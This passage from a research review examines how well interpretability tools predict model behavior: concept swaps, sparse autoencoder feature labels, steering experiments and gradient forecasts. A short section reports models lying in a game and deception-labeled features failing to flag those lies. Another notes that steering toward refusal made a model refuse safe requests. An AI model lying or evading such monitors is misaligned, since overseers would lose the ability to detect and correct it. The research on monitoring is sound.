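|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Activate known-answer features | Names a sport | Named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Inhibit known-answer features | Declines or hedges | Sometimes gave words such as "Hypothetical" |
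| Michael Jordan's sport | Activate unknown-name features | Declines | Did not decline |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Activate known-answer features | Invents a paper | Invented a paper |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Inhibit known-answer features | Declines | Declined once the inhibition was strong enough |

These predictions are less specific than the prediction of "Sacramento", since the account implies that the model will name a sport for Batkin but not which one. One of them also failed. Activating the unknown-name features did not stop the model from answering about Jordan, so something outside the identified features must have kept it answering. Lindsey and colleagues also had to make the edits quite strong compared with the features' ordinary activity, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

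Without any edit, Haiku answered the Karpathy question by crediting the researcher Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper he did not write. The known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name. This suggests that the unedited model will invent facts most often about people whose names it has seen frequently but whose work it can't recall. Lindsey and colleagues don't test this prediction on a larger set of names. A forecast based only on how often each name appears in the training data might be as accurate.

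### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They describe their published cases as successes and a biased sample, and say that even in these cases they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The successful swaps therefore don't show how well the method would work on Haiku's behavior in general.

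The method fixes attention patterns, so a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. In the antonym circuit, a crucial step from "antonym" to "large" seems to work by changing where heads attend. The graph couldn't show this step, so Lindsey and colleagues had to infer it. They describe it as a kind of counterexample to their approach.

### Swaps over larger sets of prompts

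*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported success rates for swaps on newer Claude models over whole sets of questions. It used a tool called the Jacobian lens instead of tracing a graph for each prompt. The lens assigns a direction at each layer to every token in the model's vocabulary. It estimates how a small change in the residual stream affects the model's present and later outputs, averaged over 1,000 varied texts. The direction for "spider" is the one that, on average, makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point.

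To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each direction the residual stream h contains, then exchange the two amounts:

before: h = a · v(spider) + b · v(ant) + rest

after: h = b · v(spider) + a · v(ant) + rest

The ordinary swap thus uses amounts already present in the activation, unlike the sixfold injection in the antonym experiment. However, the researchers apply the swap at every token and across a range of layers.

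For a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. It also worked on a planned rhyme. After a line ending in "night", the model had been about to write "coming fight". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light", it wrote "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme.

The researchers then tested swaps on 50 two-step factual questions, picking each replacement at random from the same category as the original concept. The predicted answer became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is stronger evidence than a few chosen examples because the facts determine the predicted answer after each swap, so researchers have little room to reinterpret the result.

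A successful swap could still be misleading if the "ant" direction itself contained some of the answer "6", because the edit would then insert the answer directly and the model would not need to compute it from "ant". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as expected if the model still had to compute the answer from the concept.

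They also tested whether these directions matter more than other representations of the same concept. For 90 two-step questions, they built a representation of the intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that a few lens directions can express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it produced the predicted answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when they also prevented it from changing the lens part later in the network.

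A harder version tested one swap on several questions. If "France" is an input that many later steps can use, replacing it with "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent together. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%).

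Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. Countries had the strongest presence and swapped most reliably, while number words had the weakest and swapped poorly. Either the model processes small numbers in a different way, or the lens directions for number words don't match the representation it uses. In both cases the first premise fails, because the edited direction doesn't carry the concept. Researchers can measure this presence before editing the model, so they could use it to predict which swaps will work on new questions. Gurnee and colleagues found the relationship by inspecting their existing results, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

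Anthropic's researchers ran these swaps on the company's own models, whose activations outsiders can't edit. Work on open models has begun. Neuronpedia presents replications and extensions of attribution graphs by researchers from several organizations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model.

### Predicting that a swap will change nothing

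Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that a swap would change answers that require the model to report a concept or reason with it, but would not affect routine uses of the same information. They based this prediction on an analogy between the lens directions and a "global workspace", a theory from neuroscience in which the brain shares a small amount of information among many processes while routine processing continues without it.

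They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" inside the model's computation. The model then named the language as French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. The same pattern appeared across eight passages in various languages.

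An edit that does nothing would also leave the Spanish intact, so the changed answers are essential for showing that the edit had an effect. Someone who knew only the model's outputs would have had no obvious reason to expect a split between naming a language and writing in it, since both require the model to recognize the language.

A second experiment used the length of a line of text. When the model continued a passage with regular line breaks, swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the next break. The same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65 when the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, and from F to S when they asked for the first letter of that number. Across 11 passages, the swap reliably changed both answers to match but did not reliably move the line breaks.

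## Steering with sparse autoencoder features: the label's prediction and the result

In the swap experiments, researchers knew which step of a computation they were editing. Much of the work on steering starts with only a single feature and a short label. If the label is "the Golden Gate Bridge", researchers expect that strengthening the feature will make the model write about the bridge. But they usually base labels on the texts where a feature is active, without checking how the feature affects the output.

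### How researchers train and label features

A sparse autoencoder learns to take a model's activations apart and rebuild them. Its first layer, the encoder, reads an activation x and computes an activity fᵢ(x), which is zero or positive, for each feature. Its second layer, the decoder, gives each feature a fixed direction dᵢ and adds these directions in proportion to the activities:

x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

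where b is a constant. Training adjusts both layers to minimize, on average over many tokens,

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x)·‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)·‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activation. The second penalizes each active feature, which keeps most features at zero. Neither term measures the text the model writes.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The largest had 34 million features, though about 65% of them were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the original activations.

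The features come without names, so researchers collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and they or a language model write a phrase describing what the texts share. To check such labels, Templeton and colleagues chose four features with straightforward meanings and had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the labels well, but weak ones less so. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, is weakly active on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security, because most of the text on which this feature is active has nothing to do with the bridge.

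It is harder to measure how reliably a feature is active on text that fits its label. As a basic check, Templeton and colleagues found that the bridge feature was on average the most active feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

To steer with a feature, researchers change its activity and leave the rest of the activation alone. Clamping fixes the activity at a chosen value c:

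x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) · dᵢ

Suppose a feature's maximum activity on ordinary text is 4, and researchers clamp it to ten times that, or 40. Where the feature is inactive, they add 40·dᵢ to the residual stream. Where its activity is already 3, they add 37·dᵢ. A simpler method adds the same amount at every token. Clamping the feature to zero removes it, and clamping it to a negative value pushes the activation in the opposite direction, although the encoder never produces negative activities.

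### What activates a feature and what it causes

Researchers who predict the result from the label assume, often without saying so, that a feature's effect on the output matches the texts that activate it. There is some reason to expect this, because texts tend to stay on a subject. A passage that has just mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge is likely to mention it again, so a feature that represents the bridge should make words about it more likely. This holds for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which is most active on text about the bridge and, when strengthened, makes the model write about the bridge.

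The same reasoning suggests that the text that activates a feature should differ from the text it promotes when the feature records a word the model has just read, because such a feature promotes the words that usually come next. One such feature, in a Gemma 2 model (one of Google's open language models), is strongly active on the word "primary". When Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, strengthened it after the words "She saw a", the model first wrote about a teacher and then, at a higher strength, kept repeating the word "school". In both cases it wrote as if the previous word had been "primary".

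A label based on a feature's activating texts can also miss an effect that the feature does have. Arad and colleagues found a feature in a later layer that promotes the word "hair", although none of the tokens that activate it most strongly are among the hair-related tokens it promotes. When they steered with it at a suitable strength, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

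Even without steering, a feature's activity is a poor guide to its importance. Templeton and colleagues give an example, which they call somewhat cherry-picked. They asked Claude for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and ablated features to see which supported "Sacramento" over "Albany". Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The feature for California, an obvious intermediate step, ranked 97th by activity.

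### Golden Gate Claude and other early successes

Templeton and colleagues labeled the features using texts where they were active, then steered with them on prompts where they were inactive, so the labels were not based on the steered outputs. When the researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the same effect, in which turning up the feature makes the model's replies focus on the bridge.

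A feature for errors in code gave a more detailed test. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It was also active on other mistakes in code, such as division by zero. Clamping the feature to three times its maximum activation on correct code led the model to print an error message. The model did the opposite on faulty code when the feature was clamped to minus five times its maximum, giving the result the code would have produced without the bug.

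The most specific prediction came from a feature active on functions that add numbers. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a function that multiplies and asked what it returns for 1 and 2. Normally the model correctly answered 2. With the addition feature set to five times its maximum activation, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. The feature's label implied this particular wrong answer, as with "Sacramento" in the swap test.

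These results support the premise for these features, but they are individual demonstrations without success rates. Another effect, the model rewriting the faulty code, depended on details of the prompt. The predictions follow from labels the researchers already had, but the paper has no dated record of the predictions, so they get the middle grade for timing.

### The social-bias study

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social biases and political views in the same model. The researchers steered with each feature at nine strengths, from −20 to 20. They measured general knowledge with two benchmarks, MMLU and PubMedQA, and reliance on stereotypes with a third, BBQ. They also used multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

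Steering any of the 29 features between −5 and 5 did little damage to general knowledge. Accuracy fell sharply outside that range, so the researchers looked for effects on bias and opinions only within it.

| Feature label | What the researchers measured | Change with stronger steering |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | Up 50 percentage points |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | Down 47 points |
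| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-immigration answers | From 25% to almost none |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | Up 21.6 points |
| A feature specific to immigration | Anti-immigration answers | Changed by 3.9 points |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias score | Up 10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias score | Up 13% |

The first three results match what someone would expect from the labels. The fourth and fifth do not, because the abortion feature affected answers about immigration much more than the immigration feature did. Neither label suggests this difference, though an outsider could have guessed that the abortion feature might well have some effect, since views on the two issues often go together in political writing.

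The label "gender bias awareness" doesn't indicate a direction, since a model more occupied with gender bias could avoid stereotypes or dwell on them. Templeton and colleagues had already strengthened a feature with this label and asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. The model stopped mixing "she" and "he" and wrote that people typically complete such a sentence with a feminine pronoun. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) lists the feature under the same number, so it was the same one. The nurse example would have predicted the rise in the gender bias score better than the label did. The rise in age bias is harder to explain, because the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age.

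Some labels predicted useful effects. Raising the strength of the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias questions. A feature for political neutrality raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutrality. But if the questions had two options, random answers would also produce 50%.

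The study's estimates are noisy because the researchers drew only ten answers per question, and with 29 features and many measures, a few surprising effects could arise by chance. In preliminary tests, prompts meant to shift the model's views had side effects comparable to those of steering, so some off-target effects may come from associations the model has learned rather than from a fault in the features. The researchers still conclude that the contexts in which a feature is active need not match its effect on outputs.

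*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a side effect that the label can't explain. Steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, toward refusal made it refuse more safe requests, as one might expect from steering too strongly. But its scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning also fell, although it refused none of the test questions. Side effects also appear in steering more generally. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering against stereotypes in fine-tuned models mainly suppressed unrelated outputs.

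### Hundreds of labels against prompting and simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested labels on a much larger scale in *AxBench* and compared steering with other ways to get the same behavior. They used two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they took 500 automatically generated labels from Neuronpedia and steered with the corresponding features while the model responded to ordinary instructions. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept on half of the instructions, and measured performance on the other half.

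A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a single rating of 0 makes the score 0. A response that discusses only the bridge and doesn't address the question therefore scores 0.

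Steering with autoencoder features averaged 0.165, compared with 0.894 for prompts that told the model to include the concept. Since the lowest score above zero is 1, at least five in six steered responses must have received a 0 on at least one of the three ratings. LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, averaged 0.615. Difference-in-means, a simple steering method, also did better than the autoencoder features, averaging 0.239. It finds a steering direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This requires examples, 144 per concept here, but no autoencoder.

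Steering may have failed because the label was wrong about the feature's effect or because the strength needed to bring out the concept ruined the answer, and the overall score doesn't show which. *Mind the Coherence Gap* found the second problem when it compared prompting with a steering tool from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Comparing steering with prompting also tests control of the model more than prediction of its behavior. A prompt is a better way to get text about the bridge, but it doesn't show what a particular feature will do.

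Wu and colleagues also tested the premise more directly by checking whether a feature that detects a concept better also steers toward it better. For each concept, they used the labeled examples to pick the feature whose activity best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. They measured detection as the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. Choosing features this way raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A classifier based only on word counts reached 0.914 on detection without using the model's internals.

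Wu and colleagues warn that Neuronpedia's labels tend to describe individual words and miss broader concepts, so the poor scores are partly due to the labeling. They tested the kind of labels researchers commonly produce, and better labels might score higher.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues replied that *AxBench* had steered with the wrong features. They describe each feature by the 20 tokens that its direction promotes most when they multiply it by the model's output weights. Two scores then show which role the feature plays:

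- **Input score.** The share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also among those 20.
- **Output score.** How much more probable the best-ranked of the 20 tokens becomes when researchers strongly activate the feature after the neutral words "In my experience,". The score also takes the token's rank into account.

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of about 0.000005. The "hair" feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Few features score high on both. Input scores are high and output scores are close to zero in the first half of the network, and the pattern reverses in the last third.

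The few features that score high on both often behave like the "primary" feature. One that is active on the word "contact" led the model to write "lenses" repeatedly, and one for forms of "have" led it to write "been". Arad and colleagues measured how often the generated words appear next to each feature's top token in ordinary text, and found that they often do for features with high input scores. A researcher could therefore use the same label to predict the word that usually follows "contact" instead of "contact" itself. Arad and colleagues described the pattern after seeing the outputs and didn't test it as a forecast.

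To test whether output scores identify features that steer well, they first counted how many of a feature's 20 tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average rose from about 0.5–0.6 per text for all features to 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random didn't raise the average. Some of this increase is to be expected, because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens. A rerun of *AxBench* was a more independent test, since its judge looks for the concept in the label. The table gives scores for two layers of the larger model.

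| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder features, original test | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Autoencoder features, rerun with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement when they compare their selected features with the original test. Compared with their own rerun of that test, selection raised the score by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the increase over the original test appeared in the rerun, before they discarded any features. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why the rerun scored higher than the original.

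The average for the selected features also leaves out every concept whose feature had a low output score, whereas the averages for prompting and LoRA include those concepts. The improvement therefore doesn't help someone who wants to steer toward one of the excluded concepts.

Computing the output score requires one run of the model with the feature turned up, so it is a small steering experiment. The score therefore shows that a feature's observed effect in one context predicts its effects in others, and that labels become more useful once researchers discard features with no visible effect. It doesn't show that researchers can predict a feature's steering effect from its activating texts alone.

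### Labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came closer to supporting that inference. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with subjects such as "baseball", and looked for features that matched a tag. A feature matched if the share of tokens it was active on reached a threshold in posts with the tag but not in other posts. They then steered the 9-billion-parameter model with the 50 best matches among the features that also passed a test of their output score.

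On several forums, these features did about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but worse than prompting. When rated on the concept alone, they nearly matched prompting. A hundred randomly chosen features with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as low as Wu and colleagues had reported, so the improvement did not come from a more generous setup. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, and also tested it on another layer and four other forums.

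Dropping the output score from the selection made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen found this surprising, since the remaining steps use only the input side. One explanation is that their matching favors features that stay active through much of a post, which are likely to represent its subject. Text about baseball tends to continue with more about baseball, whereas the word "primary" tends to be followed by a different word, "school". If this is right, the premise holds better for subjects than for single words.

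Part of the gain came from the choice of features rather than the new labels. Even with their old Neuronpedia labels, the selected features steered better than random ones. The test also included only the 50 best matches, which were the most promising features, and most features in an autoencoder may not match any tag so well.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examined a related selection method that ranks features by how strongly their activity correlates with a behavior. The highest-ranked features did not give the best steering. An autoencoder often splits one concept among several features, and lower-ranked features could steer about as well if their directions were similar to that of a probe for the behavior.

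### Features labeled as deception

The gap between a feature's label and its use matters most when the feature might reveal dangerous behavior. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception but warned against reading too much into this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested such labels with a game that gives models a reason to lie. When the models lied, the features labeled as deception did not behave as their labels implied.

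One possible reason is the way researchers label features. They call something a deception feature because it activates on texts that are openly about deception, such as a story about a liar. But a model that lies in a game may write an ordinary-looking denial that never mentions deception. The label could then accurately describe the texts that activate the feature, while the feature is useless for detecting the model's own lies. Anyone who wants to use such a feature as a warning sign would have to test it on cases where the model is known to lie.

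### When a label is a good guide

A feature may not have a single effect to predict. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few features had a consistent effect. Features connected with facts, such as the country a city belongs to, often had effects that varied in only a few ways, while the effects of features connected with operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly varied widely.

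This makes sense for a feature that helps with copying. Removing it may lower the score of "enlarged" when that should be the next word, and may lower the score of something else in another prompt. A label such as "repeats earlier text" can be right about the feature's role without implying which words will change. Predicting those also requires knowing the prompt and the rest of the circuit. Hoang and colleagues removed features at their ordinary strength, so their results don't directly show how consistent the effects of strong clamping are.

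A steering result that matches the label's prediction is also limited evidence that the autoencoder has found a concept the model uses. Hoang and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that autoencoders with encoders or decoders frozen at random values did about as well at causal editing as fully trained ones. A label can therefore help predict an edit's effect even if the feature is not a natural unit of the model's computation.

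Labels are most reliable as descriptions of the texts that strongly activate a feature. They predict the effects of steering best when they name a subject that text tends to stay on, when a trial run has confirmed that the feature affects the output, and when the steering is not strong enough to damage the model's other abilities. Even then, we can safely predict only that the subject will appear more often. The label alone does not indicate whether the model will become more or less biased, or what else will change. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, forecasts some side effects from statistics about the feature.

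## Forecasting a feature's steering effect before steering

A feature's label can suggest which topic steering will bring out, but not how much the output will shift or what else will change. Researchers with access to the model's weights can calculate a prediction for either before steering, then compare it with the measured effect.

### The first-order formula

Let h be the residual stream at one token, and let φ(h) be some later quantity, such as the score of a candidate word or the activity of a feature in a later layer. Steering adds α times a direction d to h. The gradient ∇φ(h) is a list with one number for each entry of h, which gives the rate at which φ rises as that entry rises. If α is small enough for these rates to stay roughly constant, the contributions of the entries add up:

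φ(h + αd) − φ(h) ≈ α · (∇φ(h) · d)

Computing the right-hand side doesn't require steering the model. The model processes the original prompt once, and a backward pass (the calculation that training uses to update the weights) gives the gradient. The same gradient works for every direction d.

Suppose the stream has only two entries, h = (1, 2), and φ(h) = h₁² + 3h₂. The gradient is (2h₁, 3) = (2, 3). For d = (0.6, 0.8), its dot product with d is 2 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.6. With α = 0.1, the forecast rise is 0.36 and the true rise is 0.3636. With α = 5, the forecast rise is 18 and the true rise is 27. The error in this example is 0.36α², so making the edit 50 times larger makes the error 2,500 times larger.

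Large edits cause other errors in a real network. An inactive later feature can have a gradient of zero, so the formula forecasts no change, although a strong edit may push the feature over its threshold. Normalization can instead make the formula overestimate the change. The network rescales the stream to a standard length, so when α is very large, the stream contains little except d, and increasing α further changes almost nothing.

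Forecasts can also guide the choice of steering direction. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) chose steering vectors based on the feature changes they predicted each vector would cause.

### How far the formula holds

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested gradient forecasts on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. φ was the log-probability of the correct answer in tasks such as completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They steered at the last token of the prompt, once in each direction, and compared the measured effect per unit of steering with the gradient forecast.

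With very small steps, the forecast had the right sign for all 380 feature-task pairs, and the median ratio of measured to forecast effect was between 1.000 and 1.001 in each model. However, these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so the test mostly confirms that the gradient calculation was correct.

They then added larger amounts, scaled to each feature's highest activity on the test prompts. The table covers 756 other pairs and gives the range across the four models.

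| Amount added | Pairs where the effect differed from the forecast by more than half | How often steering changed the top first token of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum activity | 4–24% | 5–22% |
| Five times the maximum | 65–74% | 30–68% |

The forecast therefore tends to fail at the steering strengths that often change the answer. The Golden Gate Claude demonstration used ten times the feature's maximum activity. The model was different and larger, but these results suggest that a gradient would have predicted the size of that effect poorly.

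Removing a feature at its ordinary strength is usually a smaller edit. When Guo and colleagues ablated single features, the gradient predicted the correct sign in 91% to 97% of cases where the ablation had any effect. They specified this test and the small-step test before computing the results, but added the larger-step tests afterward.

A gradient forecast uses the model's internals but isn't a mechanistic account. It gives the size of an effect on the prompts where researchers computed the forecast, but doesn't identify the steps that produce the effect or predict what would happen on other prompts.

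### What observed activations leave open

Researchers often choose features by a cheaper method, ranking them by how closely their activity tracks a behavior on ordinary prompts. Guo and colleagues give an example from the larger Gemma model, which assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt about Turkey. Ablating the feature that ranked first on such a score barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature that ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only about a quarter as large. The researchers chose the example after seeing their overall results, but they also give a general argument for why this can happen:

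1. The score depends only on the activations that the prompts produced and the outputs that accompanied them.
2. These activations differ from one another only along certain directions, which make up their span.
3. The average edit moves the activation at least partly outside the span.
4. Other functions could match the model on every observed activation and still respond differently outside the span.

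If all four premises hold, the same score is compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. Suppose the stream has two entries that are equal on every prompt, and consider the family of functions

output = h₂ + c · (h₁ − h₂)

The term in brackets is zero on every prompt, so the value of c doesn't affect the data. A regression of the output on h₁ gives a slope of 1 whatever c is. But steering by adding 1 to h₁ alone changes the output by c, which could be 0, 5 or −5.

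For the third premise, Guo and colleagues grouped prompts with the same task, answer and length, and measured how much of each steering edit lay outside the group's span. The median was between 99.94% and 99.97% of the edit's length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so its span had at most 10 dimensions, while the stream has between 768 and 4,096 entries at each token. Even a random direction would typically lie about 99% or more outside so small a span, which makes the result less surprising. A much larger and more varied set of prompts could cover many more directions, and the researchers make no claim about the span of all possible prompts.

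The fourth premise holds for someone who knows only the observed activations and outputs. A researcher who has the weights can rule out the alternative functions by computing the gradient. The argument therefore implies only that these scores alone are not enough to predict steering effects.

A regression can also mislead when the edit stays within the span of the observed activations. If an activation takes only the values −1 and 1 and the output is its cube, the observed outputs are also −1 and 1. A line through these points has a slope of 1, but the cube's slope at both points is 3. Correlated activations cause another error, because one feature's regression coefficient includes the effects of others that vary with it, while steering changes the activation only along that feature's direction.

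These errors were large in practice. For features chosen by an observational score, the gradient effect was typically only 3% to 5% of what a regression implied. For features chosen for their large regression slopes, the measured effect was typically below 1% of the slope, and it had the opposite sign for 21% to 50% of pairs, depending on the model. Noise in the regressions could explain many of the sign disagreements, but not the gap in size.

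The difference affected which features looked best for steering. In 16 of 28 model-task combinations, the gradient identified the feature with the largest measured response to steering at one maximum activity. The observational score did so in three and the regression slope in one.

### The same feature in different contexts

The gradient in the formula depends on h, so adding the same direction can have different effects on different prompts. A single forecast for a feature is useful only if its effects are similar across contexts, which Hoang and colleagues found to be rare in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. For each context in which a feature was active, they ran the model on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation, once with the feature and once without it. They recorded the change Δ in the scores of all possible next tokens, then computed

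consistency = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δⱼ) over all pairs of contexts i and j

The cosine ignores the size of the changes and is 1 when two changes point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. The average can also be near zero when a feature pushes the scores one way in half the contexts and the opposite way in the other half, so Hoang and colleagues also checked whether the changes lay along a shared line, formed a few clusters, or varied within a small number of dimensions.

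They examined three kinds of autoencoder. Of the 10,632 features connected with the country a city belongs to that had at least eight usable contexts, only 25 (about 0.2%) met the standard for one consistent direction. About 19% showed some simpler structure, usually variation within a few dimensions. Of the 239 cases for features connected with operations such as copying or applying a rule from the prompt, 3 showed one consistent direction and another 3 showed variation within a few dimensions.

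A feature can be important even if the direction of its effect is inconsistent. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to arbitrary groups of words, and nine features affected the model's answers without any of them having a consistent direction of effect. Removing all nine lowered the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

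The exact shares depend on the thresholds Hoang and colleagues chose, and they used at most 64 contexts per feature, all at one layer of one model. They cite Tan and colleagues (2024) and Braun and colleagues (2025), who similarly found that the effects of steering vectors can vary with the input and the wording of the prompt, and may even be the opposite of what was intended. A forecast could therefore be accurate about the average effect but have the wrong sign for many individual prompts.

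### Forecasting side effects

Duan tried to forecast which features would have consistent effects and which would disturb many others. The study took 300 features from each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. It added each feature's direction with α = 1 at the last token of short Wikipedia passages, including some where the feature was inactive. Two measures describe the result:

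- **Stability.** The average cosine between the change in token scores in one context and the mean change over all contexts.
- **Collateral spread.** The average number of features in a later layer whose activity changes by more than 0.05. For some tests, Duan divided this by the average size of the change in token scores, so that a feature wouldn't look worse merely because it had a stronger effect.

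The forecasts used statistics computed without steering with the feature, including how close its direction lies to those of other features (crowding), which features tend to be active with it, and how strongly its direction would change the token scores if it went straight to the output (its direct footprint). Duan fitted a regression to four fifths of the features and used it to rank the remaining fifth, rotating which fifth was held out. The table gives the rank correlation between forecast and measurement, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. The two baselines use only how often or how strongly a feature is active, and the full forecast leaves out how strongly it is active.

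| Model | Measure | Frequency alone | Strength alone | Full forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Stability | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 small | Features disturbed | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | Stability | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-70M | Features disturbed | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Stability | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Features disturbed | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
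| Llama 3.1 8B | Stability | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Features disturbed | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

The full forecast beat both baselines in every row, though it leaves much of the variation unexplained. In a more practical test, Duan ranked unseen features by how cleanly they should steer, then compared 25 to 32 from the top with the same number from the bottom on new passages. Duan set the criteria for success in advance. Stability here is measured without regard to sign, so a reversed effect counts as consistent.

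| Model | Stability: predicted clean | Stability: predicted messy | Collateral per unit of effect: predicted clean | Collateral per unit of effect: predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The selection succeeded on both measures only in GPT-2, and the difference in collateral there is not significant under the stricter of two corrections for multiple tests. In Pythia, only the difference in stability is statistically significant, and in Gemma and Llama, only the difference in collateral is. The predicted-clean features also had a smaller advantage over random features than over predicted-messy ones. In GPT-2, they were 0.07 more stable than the predicted-messy features but only 0.03 more stable than random ones.

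The edits were also weak. In GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma, the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after steering averaged 0.007 or less. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the advantage in stability remained, but the one in collateral was no longer significant. Forecasts that work for such small changes may not hold at the strengths people use to change what a model writes.

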